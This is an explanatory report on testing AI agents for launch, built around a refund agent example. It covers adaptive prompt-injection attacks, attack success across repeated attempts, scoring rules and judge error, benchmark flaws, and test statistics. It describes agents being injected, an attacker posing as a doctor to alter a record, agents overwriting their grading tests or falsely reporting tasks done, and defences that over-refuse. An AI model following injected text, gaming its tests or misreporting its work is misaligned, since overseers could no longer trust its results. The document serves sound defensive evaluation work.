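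Work on ordinary software shows a similar problem with fixes. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software with flaws that had no published solution. There were 524 periods when the software didn't change and the original exploit (a working attack on the flaw) no longer succeeded. In 92 of them (about 18%), a different exploit did succeed. Some of the periods may have fallen in the middle of a repair, and several could come from the same piece of work, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished repairs. But a team that reran only the original exploit would have missed the problem in all 92 periods.

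### What laboratories now publish

Laboratories describe their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. These tests increasingly include adaptive attacks, though the figures can be hard to compare.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers fixed and adaptive attacks on the company's first open-weight model. The fixed test used a single message template, which succeeded 3.1% of the time on a modified AgentDojo and 3.6% on a modified AgentDyn. A short text telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool outputs reduced these rates to 0.3% and zero. Reflection states that the results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

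To test against attackers who adapt, Reflection hired Gray Swan, whose automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual prompt injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios a persistent search could find one that did. Gray Swan ran this test in other agent software, so it apparently didn't cover the protective text in Reflection's own software. A customer who wants to rely on that text has only the results from the fixed message.

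A single score for Claude Opus 4.6 would hide how much its resistance to attack depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model, an attack on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

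Newer models have done better. In coding tests with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to a June summary by Digital Applied (2026). These rates mean different things depending on whether they are shares of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 attempts can expect an average of 0.8 successes per scenario, whereas an attacker who succeeds in 0.41% of scenarios almost always fails.

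The card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. On the updated attack set that Anthropic used in September, the rate was higher, at the 4.8% mentioned earlier, probably because the attacks were newer. A good result can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same.

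### Success by number of attempts

Two agents with the same attack success rate on single attempts can differ greatly when attackers keep trying. Suppose testers attack two refund agents in 100 scenarios, and each agent fails on 5% of single attempts. The first agent always fails in the same five scenarios and never in the others. The second has a 5% chance of failing on any attempt in any scenario. With ten attempts per scenario, attackers beat the first agent in five scenarios and the second in about 40. With 100 attempts per scenario, they still beat the first in five but beat the second in about 99.

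The first agent's engineers have five specific problems to fix. The second agent has a general weakness, so its operator will depend on stopping attackers before they make many attempts. A graph of attack success against the number of attempts would show this difference.

Real agents can fall between these extremes. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt in every scenario had had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Extrapolating from the first attempt would have been fairly accurate for ten attempts but much too pessimistic for 100. Testers could learn the rate at 100 attempts only by making 100 attempts.

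If the attack success rate is still rising steeply at the last attempt, the testers stopped too early to know where it levels off. An agent that looks safer than another after one attempt may be more vulnerable after 50.

### What a report on an adaptive test must state

The success rate depends on the attacker's resources as well as on the agent, so a report that leaves them out can't be interpreted. For the refund agent, it might contain:

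| Item | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | what the attackers knew beforehand and what they saw after each attempt | they knew the model, the refund policy and the filter's design, and saw complete logs |
| Attempts | the limit per scenario, and any practice on other systems | 100 per scenario, after 5,000 on a copy of the agent |
| Compute | the attacking models, the number of calls to them and to the agent, and the cost | 40,000 calls costing $2,000 |
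| Human hours | how many people took part, their experience and the time they spent | two experienced testers, 80 hours in total |
| Stopping rule | when the testers gave up on a scenario and when they ended the test | at the first success or after 100 attempts |

Testing should allow for what attackers know about the defence. When MELON was tested, giving the attacking program a description of how the defence worked raised its success rate by 19 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. This suits a launch test because attackers can learn a design from leaks or former employees.

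An attack can take a huge number of attempts and a great deal of computing. One gradient-based method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a single short piece of text. The shop would notice 256,000 emails, but might not notice one email that an attacker had prepared this way on another computer. A report should therefore count practice runs separately from attempts on the tested agent.

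A stopping rule prevents testers from ending a search when the result suits them. It also affects which statistics are meaningful. If testers abandon a scenario after their first success, the easiest scenarios contribute the fewest attempts, and dividing all successes by all attempts gives a misleadingly low rate. Reporting the share of scenarios in which they succeeded within 100 attempts avoids this problem. If testers stop when they run out of ideas, a report of no successes might mean either that the agent was strong or that the testers were tired.

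### Does a determined attacker always win?

If an attacker with enough time can beat every agent, an adaptive test seems useless for deciding which agents to launch. Fit and unfit agents would all fail it, so a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The results from Nasr and colleagues give this objection some support. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and small differences at that level are little help to a company choosing which one to buy.

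Testers can allow the same limited number of attack attempts against each agent. With 64 attempts per task, Chen and colleagues found success rates from 31% to 95%, a much wider spread than the original attacks' 0.5% to 4%. The original attacks also ranked some models misleadingly. They succeeded less often against Kimi K2 than against Claude Sonnet 5, but the revised attacks succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2.

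*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that fixed attacks failed to distinguish the systems tested, in this case three Anthropic models. Those attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, which left almost nothing to compare. Adaptive attacks did separate the models, with success rates of 2.72%, 5.76% and 8.19%.

The budget should reflect what an attacker could gain. Nobody would spend $5,000 to steal $40 once, but the same email might work on 1,000 orders before the shop noticed. The shop should base its budget on the most it could lose before somebody stopped the agent, not on the size of one refund. A laboratory should allow for a much richer attacker, because one successful attack might work on thousands of its customers' agents.

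Giving attackers the same number of attempts against each agent doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Reflection warns that Gray Swan had trained its prompt-injection attacker against Claude models, so the attacker may do better or worse against other models. Testing every agent with the same several attack methods and reporting the most successful method for each agent reduces this problem.

A company can also remove the actions that an attacker wants. If the refund tool can pay only the original card and the agent has no other way to move money, an attacker gains nothing by making more attempts to send money elsewhere. The tool's software has to enforce this rule, because an attacker may be able to get the model to ignore an instruction never to pay strangers.

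The shop can verify such a limit without trying every possible email. It can replace the model with a short program that requests each forbidden action from the tool, such as a payment to another card, a refund above the limit or a second refund for the same order. The tool should reject them all. This test assumes that the attacker already fully controls the model, so a more persuasive email can't change the result. The shop also has to look for combinations of permitted actions that get around the limit. If another tool lets the agent change the card on an order, the attacker could have the agent change the card and then request the refund.

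The software that enforces a limit can also have flaws, and the repairs in the study by Heldt and colleagues show how easily a fix can leave attackers another way in. But this software is a small program with precise rules about what it must refuse, so checking it is much easier for the shop than predicting how a language model will respond to every email a stranger might write.

Two systems, CaMeL and IPIGuard, apply the same idea to the whole agent. They plan its actions before it reads any outside text, so the text can't redirect the plan. He and colleagues left both out of their comparison because a fair test would need tasks in which the agent depends on outside text to do its job. The refund agent has such a task, because a plan can require it to look up the order, decide whether a refund is due and pay the original card, but the decision still depends on what the customer writes.

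Limits also make the agent less useful. A customer whose old card has expired will have to wait for a member of staff, and a stricter limit would make more customers wait. In the experiment on attack locations described earlier, a filter that withheld tools stopped every attack but more than halved the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed.

Adaptive tests are most useful for harms that the agent's permissions still allow. Because the shop's agent isn't permitted to make outside payments, testers can spend their 80 hours trying to get it to reveal another customer's address or refund kettles that aren't broken.

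## How is a pass or a failure judged?

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that is too old to qualify. The agent calls the refund tool anyway, and $30 goes to the customer's card. The agent then sends a polite reply saying the shop can't offer a refund. The scoring rule determines whether this run passes or fails. A rule that checks only the reply would pass it.

An agent can also report that it has completed a task when it hasn't. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that tells a hotel guest it has added a request for a quiet room, although the request field in the booking is still empty.

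### What each scoring rule misses

| Scoring rule | Verdict on the kettle refund | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text matching: search the reply for certain words | pass | everything the agent did, and correct answers in other words |
| Final-state check: compare databases and files with the correct result | fail | what the agent told the customer, and actions that leave no trace in those records |
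| Action check: inspect the log of tool calls | fail | tool calls that report success but change nothing |
| Judging model: a language model reads the transcript | often pass | violations in a conversation that goes smoothly |
| Human review | fail, if the reviewer checks the payment | subtle errors, especially when there are many runs to read |

Text matching takes little compute and works well when the answer is short and fixed, such as an order number. It works poorly on free text, since a search for "refund you" matches both "we can refund you" and "we can't refund you". It can also reward an agent for saying too much. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench by copying the whole database into its reply.

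A final-state check catches the $30 refund. Microsoft prefers this kind of check because an agent can reach the right result in several ways. But the check covers only the records the testers chose to compare. If the agent opens another customer's account and changes nothing, those records will show no error.

A check of the final state should also cover the agent's memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. For example, a hostile email might plant a false refund rule in the agent's memory that does no damage until the following month. A test that checked only the payments made that day would record the attack as unsuccessful.

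Checking an agent's actions suits rules such as "never open a second customer's account". Requiring one exact sequence of actions is riskier, because it can fail a good agent for skipping a redundant lookup or repeating one after an error. The log can also differ from what happened. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of the simulated tools in benchmarks, found that one tool in the medical benchmark MedAgentBench reports success without writing anything to the records.

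Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026) tested agents for business analytics, a human reviewer first mislabelled nine failures and corrected the labels only after the automated evaluation flagged them.

### Judging models and forbidden actions

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several scoring rules on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. In one conversation, much like the kettle case, an airline agent cancels a booking against policy, the conversation ends politely, and the judging model passes it.

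The main experiment used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge's input included the tool calls, so it had evidence of the cancellation. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of conversations, which shows that a judge can be very consistent and still be wrong.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing the automated results. In 53 of them, the agent had made a wrong decision about changing the database: it made a forbidden change, omitted a required one, or got the details or timing wrong. Eleven of the 53 involved forbidden changes. Another 55 conversations were correct in every respect. The judging models in this table read complete transcripts:

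| Scoring rule | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final-state check | 40 | 11 | 9 |
| Simple write check | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with or without the policy | 6 to 9 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 34 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 51 | 11 | 40 |

The simple write check tests only whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred. It catches all 11 forbidden changes by definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. Its score of 24 out of 53 decisions is a fairer measure. Most of the decisions it missed were changes of the right kind with the wrong details or timing, such as a refund of $300 instead of $30.

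When given the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught almost every wrong decision, but it also marked 40 of the 55 correct conversations as failures. A team that tested this judge only on known failures would miss those errors and think the judge was excellent.

The two checks that don't use a model had an advantage because they relied on the benchmark's answer key. The shop has no answer key for live conversations, but it writes its own test cases, so it can record the correct refund for each one.

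Human labels are also imperfect. Im and the colleague agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy. After they met to clarify the criteria and labelled the conversations again, they agreed in 74%. If two people who have read the same policy disagree that often, the policy is probably part of the problem, and the shop should settle what its refund rules mean before it tests an agent on them.

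Better evidence can make automated scoring more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues scored runs using a record of the agent's steps, they caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of good runs. Scoring the text alone caught about as many failures but produced five times as many false alarms. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tells its judging model to treat database changes as the truth and to count successful tool calls instead of relying on the agent's summary.

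Microsoft uses its judging model much more narrowly. Programs check the records, and the model checks one point of wording, such as whether the reply says that a quiet room is not guaranteed. In the old kettle example, a program could check that no money moved and that the agent opened only one account. A model could then check whether the reply tells the customer that the shop has refused the refund.

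### Correcting a failure rate for judge error

Some failures, such as a rude reply or a promise the shop can't keep, leave no record in a database. If the shop uses a judging model to count them, it can correct the total for the judge's errors, provided it knows the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of good runs it passes).

The judge flags some real failures and, by mistake, some good runs:

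observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of runs as failures, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true failure rate is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,500 runs, that would mean 100 real failures. The judge flags 80 of those and 70 of the 1,400 good runs, for a total of 150, or 10%. Almost half the flagged runs are false alarms, and 20 real failures pass.

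To measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to check a random sample of the runs it passed as well as the ones it flagged. Reviewing only flagged runs reveals the false alarms but not how many failures the judge missed.

The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than guessing, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is then close to zero. Im's results for GPT-4.1-mini imply a sensitivity of about 7.6% and a specificity of about 96.8% on whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly. The judge marked about 5.1% of conversations as failures, from which the formula estimates a true failure rate of 43%. That estimate would be about 30% if the specificity were 96%, and about 55% if it were 98%. A sample of 120 conversations is too small to measure specificity precisely enough to choose between these estimates.

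The formula can also give a negative rate. If a judge with the sensitivity and specificity in the first example flags only 3% of runs, the estimate is −2.7%. The true rate may be close to zero, or the specificity may be higher than the team believed. This problem is most likely with good agents, whose real failures can be rarer than the judge's false alarms.

A judge's error rates may change on new material, even if they were measured well. If its sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40 on attacks written in German, an observed rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 14.3% instead of 6.7%. The judge also reads the same hostile email as the agent, so attackers may write text that influences the judge. The shop should therefore measure the judge's errors again whenever it introduces a new kind of attack.

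### Attacks that never reached the data

Garak is a program that tests language models for weaknesses. According to its documentation, the AgentBreaker module uses an attacking model to study each of an agent's tools and write attacks to exploit them. The module then talks to the agent to check whether an attack worked. By default, a judging model scores the results, with a confidence cutoff of 0.7.

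AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026) summarises a Red Hat article from 2 December on trials of AgentBreaker. The tested agents handled customer support, travel bookings and medical records. With a limit of 10 requests, 84.6% of their tool calls were invalid, compared with 55.8% with a limit of 50. Missing customer or patient identifiers accounted for 98.1% of the invalid calls.

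In the 50-request runs, policy violations occurred 79% of the time when a tool did return valid data. In one run, the attacker posed as a Dr. Morgan and got the agent to save a note to a patient's record without a clinician's approval. Even a highly vulnerable agent can't make this mistake if it can't find any patients.

The trials also compared the verdicts of a judging model, Gemma 4 31B, with evidence from the databases. The two disagreed in 668 of 1,237 cases (54%), while coin tosses would have disagreed with the evidence in about half. The 54% figure combines missed violations with false alarms, so it can't be used on its own to correct the judge's results with the formula above.

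An attack that never reached valid data should count as no result. Fit and unfit agents would both receive the message "customer not found", so this outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1. Counting it as a pass makes the agent look safer only because the test was broken.

Suppose the shop runs 200 attacks, and 150 of them end early because the order number in the email doesn't exist in the test database. Of the other 50, 20 succeed. If the shop counted the 150 invalid runs as passes, it would report an attack success rate of 10%, but the rate among the valid runs is 40%. If all 200 order numbers had existed, the rate could have been anywhere from 10% to 85%. The shop should add the missing orders and rerun those 150 attacks.

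If an agent finds an email suspicious and decides not to look up the order, it has resisted the attack, and testers should not call the run invalid. The run is invalid if the order does not exist, because that is a fault in the test. A program can tell these cases apart by checking whether the order exists and whether the agent requested it.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a testing tool that excludes all errors in the agent's tools from scoring, on the grounds that they reflect the reliability of the underlying software and not the agent's behaviour. This goes too far for a launch test, where a run should fail if the agent responds badly to a tool error, for example by paying twice after the payment service times out. In Microsoft's benchmark, an average of 77.5% of failed runs involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the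 agent didn't recover.

A broken test environment usually makes an agent look worse at ordinary tasks and more resistant to attacks. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as failures of the agent. In a security test, the report also must not count them as passes. One project AI Village presented at the security conference DEF CON validates each test environment before an agent enters it. It marks a scenario as unsupported if the attack software can't reach the point of attack or can't observe whether the attack succeeded. If this leaves a whole type of attack untested, the report should include that gap. OWASP's *AI security testing* treats such gaps as findings.

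### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. Its two main requirements are that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and that the agent passes only if it completes the task. To meet the first requirement, testers must clear leftover data between runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and confirm that each task has a solution. To meet the second, they must, among other things, provide evidence of a judging model's accuracy and make sure final-state checks accept every correct result and detect unwanted changes elsewhere. Under a third part of the checklist, developers should disclose known flaws, estimate their effect and compare results with suitable baselines.

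The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. Some of the errors were large:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | an agent that does nothing passes every task where the right response is to refuse | a do-nothing agent scores 38% |
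| SWE-Lancer (programming) | agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | an agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | tests vary the numbers but not the size or layout of the data | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | text matching ignores wrong additions, and a judging model accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

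The do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35% on the same τ-bench tasks. In the refusal tasks, the correct result was an unchanged database, and the scoring rule didn't check whether the agent had looked anything up or told the customer about the refusal. The shop can guard against this by pairing each refusal case with a nearly identical one in which the customer is owed a refund. An agent that does nothing will then fail at least half the cases.

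The researchers also helped correct CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. For one type of attack, its scoring rule looked for the command SLEEP in the database log. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This had inflated scores by 32.5 points. In another type of attack, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server. The researchers became suspicious because agents passed every time, and found that an agent could pass by contacting the server itself. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

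Newer versions of a benchmark can have faults of their own. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* found that cancelling a flight in τ²-bench doesn't release the seats. To check whether defects like this could change a verdict, the audit added bookings and cancellations by hand to the benchmark's correct solutions as positive controls.

### Security at the cost of usefulness

An agent that refuses every request resists every attack, so testers should report security scores alongside the benign task success rate. This rate is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

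Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found that some achieved security through "early refusal", which made the agent unusable for complex tasks. Others raised running costs up to threefold. Many defences had looked good on existing benchmarks because the user's request in those benchmarks contains everything the agent needs, so a defence can ignore all outside text without losing points. The refund agent couldn't work that way, because the customer's complaint is outside text. The researchers built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task that depend on such text, and none of the eight defences combined strong security, usefulness and speed.

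The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that a defence blocks. Even a low rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter blocks it along with 1% of harmless emails. The filter then blocks about 100 harmless emails for every hostile one. Staff who release blocked emails by hand would soon expect every one to be harmless, and might release the hostile one too.

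Im's experiment included a safeguard that produced false alarms. Before each change to the database, a second model checked whether the conversation justified it. In one run, this model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mainly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The order record gave the status at character 950, but the safeguard's software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. The agent never made the change, yet the judging model passed the run. The shop would have needed to check the final state of the database to notice that the safeguard was blocking legitimate changes.

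In the retail tasks, forbidden changes occurred in only 0.8% of runs without the safeguards, so the safeguards had little to prevent. With all the safeguards on, the agent based on GPT-4.1 failed in 17 paired retail runs where it had succeeded without them, and succeeded in four where it had failed. This difference was not statistically significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons.

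Functional and security tests can find different problems. Zhang and colleagues found 24 new failures, none of which appeared in both kinds of test. It also helps to score each run for both correctness and safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) did this for three agents on 12 realistic tasks in which an agent might leak data without being attacked. None of the three was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario.

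Separate averages may not show how often an agent meets two requirements in the same run. If the refund agent pays the correct amount in 90% of runs and protects customers' data in 90%, it could do both in anywhere from 80% to 90% of runs.

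## How many test runs are enough?

Even if the shop's agent passes every test run and the scoring rule judges every run correctly, the agent could have a weakness that happened not to show. How high its real failure rate could be depends on the number of runs.

An agent that fails with probability p passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. If it fails 1% of the time, it has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

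(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This rate is the 95% upper bound. It is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Even after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The shop's one-page plan had only 100 hostile emails. Even if none of them works, the agent could pay out on about one such email in 34.

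The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate at or above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It is not the probability that the agent's failure rate is below the bound. In Mayo's terms, 300 clean runs are a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 1%, but not of the claim that it is below 0.1%. If the scoring rule detects only 80% of failures, the 1% bound rises to 1.25%.

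A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. The shop could lower it to 1% by planning from the start for 473 runs and allowing one failure. It can't plan for 299 runs and add 174 more only if one fails, because that gives the agent a second chance. An agent with a 1% failure rate would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The same reasoning applies to the plan's other pass mark, which requires the correct refund in at least 97% of 300 ordinary complaints. An agent that just passes has made nine mistakes, and its true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

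### Small rates and many attempts

At a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). At 0.1%, the chance is 9.5%. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance overall, the shop needs about 58 test runs without a successful attack for every attempt it expects, or more than 5,800 runs for 100 attempts. Ordinary mistakes also accumulate. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong makes about 20 mistakes in 2,000 complaints. How many mistakes are acceptable depends on the harm they do, and is part of the launch decision.

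This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That assumption did not hold when CAISI repeated attacks on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. Across five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

If every attack had been 57% likely to succeed on each attempt, fewer than one in a billion would have failed 25 times in a row, and the average success rate would have risen to almost 100%. The attacks must therefore have differed greatly in how often they worked. For example, if four-fifths of them worked 71% of the time and the rest never worked, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. CAISI's success rates also varied widely by task, from high for getting the agent to run a malicious script to low for stealing the files.

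An attack that failed 25 times isn't necessarily harmless. By the formula above, it could still work on up to 11% of attempts.

### Thirty attacks run ten times each

The 1% bound requires 300 independent runs. If the shop runs 30 attacks ten times each, it has 300 runs, but they are not independent, because the ten runs of one attack will tend to have the same result. An attack that fails once because the agent recognises its wording will probably fail the other nine times.

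Survey statisticians handle this problem, called clustering, by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per attack, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same attack. The correlation is 0 if those runs are no more alike than runs of different attacks, and 1 if they always have the same result. With ten runs per attack and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent runs, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is about 10%.

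Repeating each attack more times hardly helps. If the shop ran each attack 100 times, the 3,000 runs would be worth about 59 independent ones, and no number of repeats could raise that number above 60. The formula is a rule of thumb here, since statisticians derived it for the uncertainty of an average, not for a test record without failures.

A correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task is realistic, at least for ordinary work. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking jobs, with 25 single-turn tasks and 25 in which a simulated colleague supplied information and changed instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times. GPT-6.1 Sol fully completed 55% of its 200 single-turn attempts. If those attempts had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would have been roughly 48% to 62%. Rupawalla resampled whole tasks, keeping all eight attempts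 at each task together, and got an interval of 39.5% to 70%. The 200 attempts therefore gave about as precise an estimate as 41 independent ones would have, which implies a correlation of almost 0.6. The same calculation for the other models and settings gives correlations from about 0.1 to 0.7.

When a test has no failures, the shop can't use it to measure the correlation between repeated runs of the same attack, because every run has the same result. The shop can estimate that correlation from the positive control instead. If some attacks beat the weakened copy in all ten runs and the others never do, the correlation is close to 1. Different attacks can also be correlated with each other, so a tester shouldn't count the 63 near-copies in Gray Swan's competition as 63 independent attacks.

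### Repeats and new cases

Repeating a test case measures randomness, meaning how much the agent's behaviour varies when nothing else changes. New cases are needed to measure coverage, meaning how well the agent copes with the variety of situations it will meet. If a shop sends its agent the same hostile email 300 times, it learns a lot about how the agent handles that email but almost nothing about how it handles others.

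If a new case takes no more time or money than a repeat, 300 different cases give a better estimate of the overall failure rate than 30 cases run ten times each. Repeats are most useful after a failure. If a shop's agent pays the wrong amount on one complaint, the shop can run that complaint ten more times. Ten wrong payments would point to a specific fault that engineers can look for, such as a misread rule about discounts. If the agent gets all ten right, the mistake was probably a rare random one, and fixing how it handles that complaint won't help much.

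*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of questions that resemble them. A shop that replays known attacks after a fix may only need to know how its agent handles those attacks. To decide whether to launch, it needs generalized accuracy, because the agent will face complaints the shop hasn't received yet.

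Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. The margin for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to account for the chance that the test contained unusually easy or hard questions. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives a margin that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

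The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. Such a model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, using all the results together. The chance of a correct answer depends on how the two compare. Applied to 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower margins of error than simple averages. It requires more assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions, but evaluators can partly check these against the data.

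It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets of tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each set. On the tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from one question to another. On the arguments, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. If the shop saw the first pattern, it would need to look for the kinds of complaint the agent can't handle, but if it saw the second, the agent might get any complaint wrong.

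### The chance of succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced the measure pass^k for agents in work such as customer service, where consistency matters because a customer who is owed a refund needs the agent to succeed on the first try. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and use automatic tests to find one that works.

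To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, both runs succeed in C(6, 2) = 15 of the C(8, 2) = 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is about 54%.

The three measures can rank models differently, as Rupawalla's results on the multi-turn banking tasks show:

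| Model | Average success | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok completed more tasks at least once than any other model, but it completed none of them every time. With only 25 tasks, a pass^8 of 20% means five tasks and 8% means two, so the ranking could easily change on a different set of tasks.

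*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a much larger set, the 507 business tasks in Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark. It ran each model 20 times on each task and reset the simulated records before every attempt so that changes from one run could not affect the next. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks (its pass^20). With the same 66.5% chance on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it must have handled many tasks almost perfectly and failed repeatedly on others. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, but all 20 times on only 11%.

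In a security test, the agent has to resist every attack. If a run counts as a success when the agent resists, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once in k attempts is 1 minus the agent's pass^k.

### Measuring reliability

Repeated success is one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University propose 12 measures of reliability, grouped under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

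| Heading | What the measures cover | A problem in a refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency (4 measures) | whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost the same | it approves a refund three times out of five |
| Robustness (3) | performance after tool faults, changes in data format and rewording of the request | it misreads a date after a software update |
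| Predictability (3) | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score combining both | it is 95% confident in a wrong refund |
| Safety (2) | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | it opens an account without checking who is asking |

The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. This separates consistency from accuracy. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would score 0.04 with enough runs. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, which is so few that chance raises low scores. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every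 task would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

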